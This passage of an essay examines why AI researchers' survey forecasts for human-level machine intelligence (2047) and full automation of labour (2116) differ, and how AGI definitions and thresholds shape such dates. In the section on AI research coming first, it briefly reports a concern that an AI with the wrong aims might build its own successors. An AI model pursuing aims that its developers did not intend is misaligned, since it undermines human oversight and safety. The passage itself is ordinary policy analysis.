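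The drawback is that readers don't keep the two dates together, as the citations show, and even those who do can misunderstand them. Sarma and colleagues report both dates but say FAOL "requires not just capability but also economic deployment", although the survey's instructions excluded deployment. Readers who accept that description will see nothing strange in the gap.

The two dates therefore need at least a sentence of explanation. A report could explain that researchers gave a 50% chance by 2047 when asked about tasks and by 2116 when asked about occupations, that both questions concerned what machines could do, and that nobody knows why the answers differ. This will keep the health ministry from treating either date as settled expert opinion, though the ministry still won't know how many surgeons to train.

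### Sixty-four thresholds

A more radical response is to give up the single threshold and spell out what machines must do. Aguilera Briones (2026) points out in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* that a phrase like "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" leaves open which humans, which tasks, and what access and effort each side gets. The table lists six such choices, each with an easier and a harder setting.

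| Choice | Easier setting | Harder setting | The survey's HLMI and FAOL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of work | More than half | At least 90% | All of it |
| Human comparison | Typical worker | Worker in the top tenth | "Human workers", not specified further |
| Reliability | Right 90% of the time | Right 99% of the time | Not specified |
| Cost | Up to five times a worker's | Less than a worker's | Less than a worker's |
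| Physical work | Left out | Included | Included |
| Feasibility or adoption | Machines could do the work | Employers use machines for it | Feasibility |

In a hypothetical economy, 70% of tasks involve no physical work. An AI system there costs twice as much as the workers it could replace, and employers use it for 10% of all tasks. The share of tasks it can do depends on the standard used.

| Standard | Non-physical tasks | All tasks |
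|---|---|---|
| Beats a typical worker, right 90% of the time | 95% | 71% |
| Beats a worker in the top tenth, right 90% of the time | 85% | 61% |
| Beats a typical worker, right 99% of the time | 60% | 45% |
| Beats a worker in the top tenth, right 99% of the time | 55% | 40% |

Suppose the system must do 90% of non-physical tasks to count as human-level, with the easier option chosen for everything else. It passes, because it can do 95% of them. It fails if it has to beat workers in the top tenth, which it does on 85% of the tasks, or if it has to be right 99% of the time, which it manages on 60%. It also fails if physical work counts, if it has to be cheaper than people, or if employers have to be using it. The six choices can combine in 64 ways, and the system is human-level under seven of them.

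The table still leaves out whether to count tasks or occupations, the one choice that separates HLMI from FAOL. Suppose every office job consists of 20 tasks, and the system has a 95% chance of being able to do each one. If those chances are independent, it can do all 20 in only 36% of jobs.

Spelling out the settings is useful because different decisions depend on different settings. A labor ministry needs to know about cost and adoption, which matter much less to an agency worried about biological weapons. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that policy should depend on specific dangerous abilities, such as sophisticated cyberattacks, expert-level virology and fully autonomous AI research, rather than on an unspecified threshold for AGI. They point out that an AI system could threaten national security and still not qualify as AGI because it can't fold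 clothes.

But precise definitions help only if respondents use them. HLMI and FAOL have the same settings in every row of the table, yet the forecasts for them were 69 years apart. The easier standard in the 2019 survey also made almost no difference to how long researchers expected to wait. Sarma and colleagues add that even when people share a definition, have similar training, and look at the same data in the same organization, they often disagree widely about timelines.

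A survey can't cover 64 thresholds either. At most, researchers could ask each person about two or three in a row, as in the 2018 survey.

### If AI research comes first

There is a serious argument for keeping a single threshold, but setting it at the point where AI systems can do AI research without people, rather than at HLMI or FAOL. Such systems may speed up the development of better AI, which could then pass the remaining thresholds in quick succession. The date of the first threshold would therefore largely determine the dates of the others, and any safety methods or international agreements people want would have to be ready before it.

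Lifland and colleagues think AI will probably reach this step in 2027, and they call for an industry-wide pause or a substantial slowdown. They believe AI companies are not on track to make such a system reliably share human aims, and that letting one with the wrong aims build its successors would be extremely dangerous. If they are right, the decision to pause or slow down depends little on whether machines become able to do the last human job in 2047 or 2116.

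*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes AGI from "Recursive AI", which can carry out all of AI research and development alone, and from "Replacement AI", which does almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people. The paper notes that some strategically important kinds of AI could arrive before or after AGI.

Grace and colleagues asked researchers about the argument that, once AI does nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times faster within five years. The median answer was that the argument had an "even chance" of being broadly correct. Respondents gave a lower median chance, 20%, that global technological progress would speed up dramatically in the first two years after HLMI.

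For anyone who accepts the argument, the survey's forecast for the job of AI researcher is more relevant than either headline date. In 2016, AI Impacts found a median of 50 years until machines had an even chance of being able to do that job, compared with 40 years for HLMI. On those forecasts, HLMI would arrive before automated research could bring it about, so these respondents either pictured the future differently or had not connected the questions.

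The main reply is that physical work and institutions would still delay the remaining automation. Suppose two thresholds are 69 years apart at today's pace of progress, and automated researchers work ten times as fast. If everything speeds up, the wait falls to about seven years. But if a fifth of the original wait is for things that can't be hurried, such as building factories and running safety trials, that part still takes about 14 years and the total is about 19. Changing laws and retraining staff would delay adoption further.

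On these numbers, the reply doesn't justify a gap of 69 years, but it does show that the date of the research step can't stand in for every other date. A delay of 14 to 19 years would matter a great deal to someone choosing a career and would give governments time to respond to job losses.

The change at such a threshold may also be gradual. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) discusses a technique, reasoning step by step before answering, that begins to help only once a model is large enough. Yet performance with the technique rises smoothly with model size. The paper concludes that crossing thresholds will probably have little sudden effect, though it advises caution about abilities that nobody has seen yet.

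AI research seems to fit this pattern so far. Lifland and colleagues estimate that AI has already sped it up, even though AI can't yet replace researchers. If the effect grows gradually, tracking the share of research that AI does makes more sense than waiting for a particular day. Sarma and colleagues suggest that once AI has substantially automated more than half of AI research, governments should revisit any plans that assume AGI is distant.

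Even that trigger needs a definition. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks, which is close to half, but only of the work that researchers delegated to them.

### Where recent definitions draw the line

Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI scheme, which Morris and colleagues published in 2023, has several thresholds. It rates a system's performance in steps, the highest of which is outperforming all humans, and separately classes the system as narrow or general. A system can count as general without physical skills, though having them makes it more general. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticized the division into narrow and general and proposed five levels of generality for AI agents instead.

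*From AGI to ASI* (2026) defines AGI as median human performance on most cognitive tasks, following one step of this scheme. It adds that the first such system will already be superhuman at many tasks. AGI in this sense arrives when enough of a system's weaker abilities reach the median human level, and we can infer little from that date about when its stronger abilities did.

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues compare AI with a well-educated adult in ten separately scored, equally weighted areas. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, scored 57% overall, with full marks for mathematics and none for storing long-term memories. They describe their standard as "human-level AI, not economy-level AI". It leaves out physical skills, and they don't offer it as a direct predictor of automation.

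They also warn that the total can mislead, because a system that scored 90% but could not store new memories would be severely limited. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) similarly criticizes ordinary averages because strength in one area can hide a complete absence of ability in another. How close a system appears to human level can therefore depend on the formula. GPT-5's ten scores add up to 57%, but their geometric mean, which multiplies them together, is zero.

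Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, prefer to score AI systems on each of ten mental faculties rather than give them one total. They propose giving the same tests to AI systems and to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, then plotting where each system falls among those people on each faculty. The threshold for "human-level" could then be beating the median person on all ten faculties, or reaching the 99th percentile on all ten. The researchers say that nobody should rely on such tests alone when deploying a system in a particular setting, and that more research is needed on how the faculties relate to performance at real work.

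Economic definitions are closest to the survey's questions. Sarma and colleagues define AGI as systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. OpenAI and Microsoft have reportedly defined it as AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. That definition is easy to check, but Hendrycks, Song and colleagues object that a narrow technology like the iPhone can earn billions without being generally intelligent.

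Aguilera Briones tested how much the choice of definition matters by checking one claim against different kinds of definition. The claim was that current AI is already AGI because it outperforms a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, it held only under definitions based on task performance. It failed under those based on levels of capability, psychological tests or the efficiency of learning new skills. It could not be judged under economic definitions without evidence that AI was replacing workers. Aguilera Briones did the scoring alone, so the individual verdicts are open to dispute. But more facts about the systems would not remove the conflict between these definitions, because they measure different things.

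### A vague concept or inconsistent forecasts?

The gap is much stronger evidence that researchers' forecasts are inconsistent than that "human-level" has no clear meaning.

*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that "human-level" doesn't pick out a definite standard, because people differ widely in ability, education and access to tools, and there is no agreed list of tasks or way of combining scores. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) goes further and rejects human performance as the natural yardstick. It proposes measuring how quickly a system learns important tasks, including tasks that people can't do.

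These arguments would be just as strong if the survey's two dates had been the same, because every respondent could have answered 2050 while picturing a different machine.

People also give inconsistent answers about things that are perfectly well defined, as the wheel-of-fortune experiment showed.

The gap is therefore mainly evidence about the forecasts. Because the questions were assigned at random, each group would probably have given the other's dates if it had been asked the other's question, though this doesn't show that any individual was inconsistent. If both definitions describe one event, AI researchers as a group have no stable forecast of when it will happen.

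The gap suggests that the word "task" is unclear. If some respondents read it narrowly, their forecasts may have been consistent, and the problem would be the question's wording. This is easier to fix than the general vagueness of "human-level", because the organizers could tell respondents that a whole occupation counts as a task.

With that correction, HLMI would avoid some of the problems critics find in the broader concept. Because it would cover every task, it would need no weights or cut-off between 90% and 99%, though it would still have to specify which workers the machines must outperform. The gap is a good reason to distrust the forecasts of 2047 and 2116, but it does little to undermine the idea of machines that can do everything people can.
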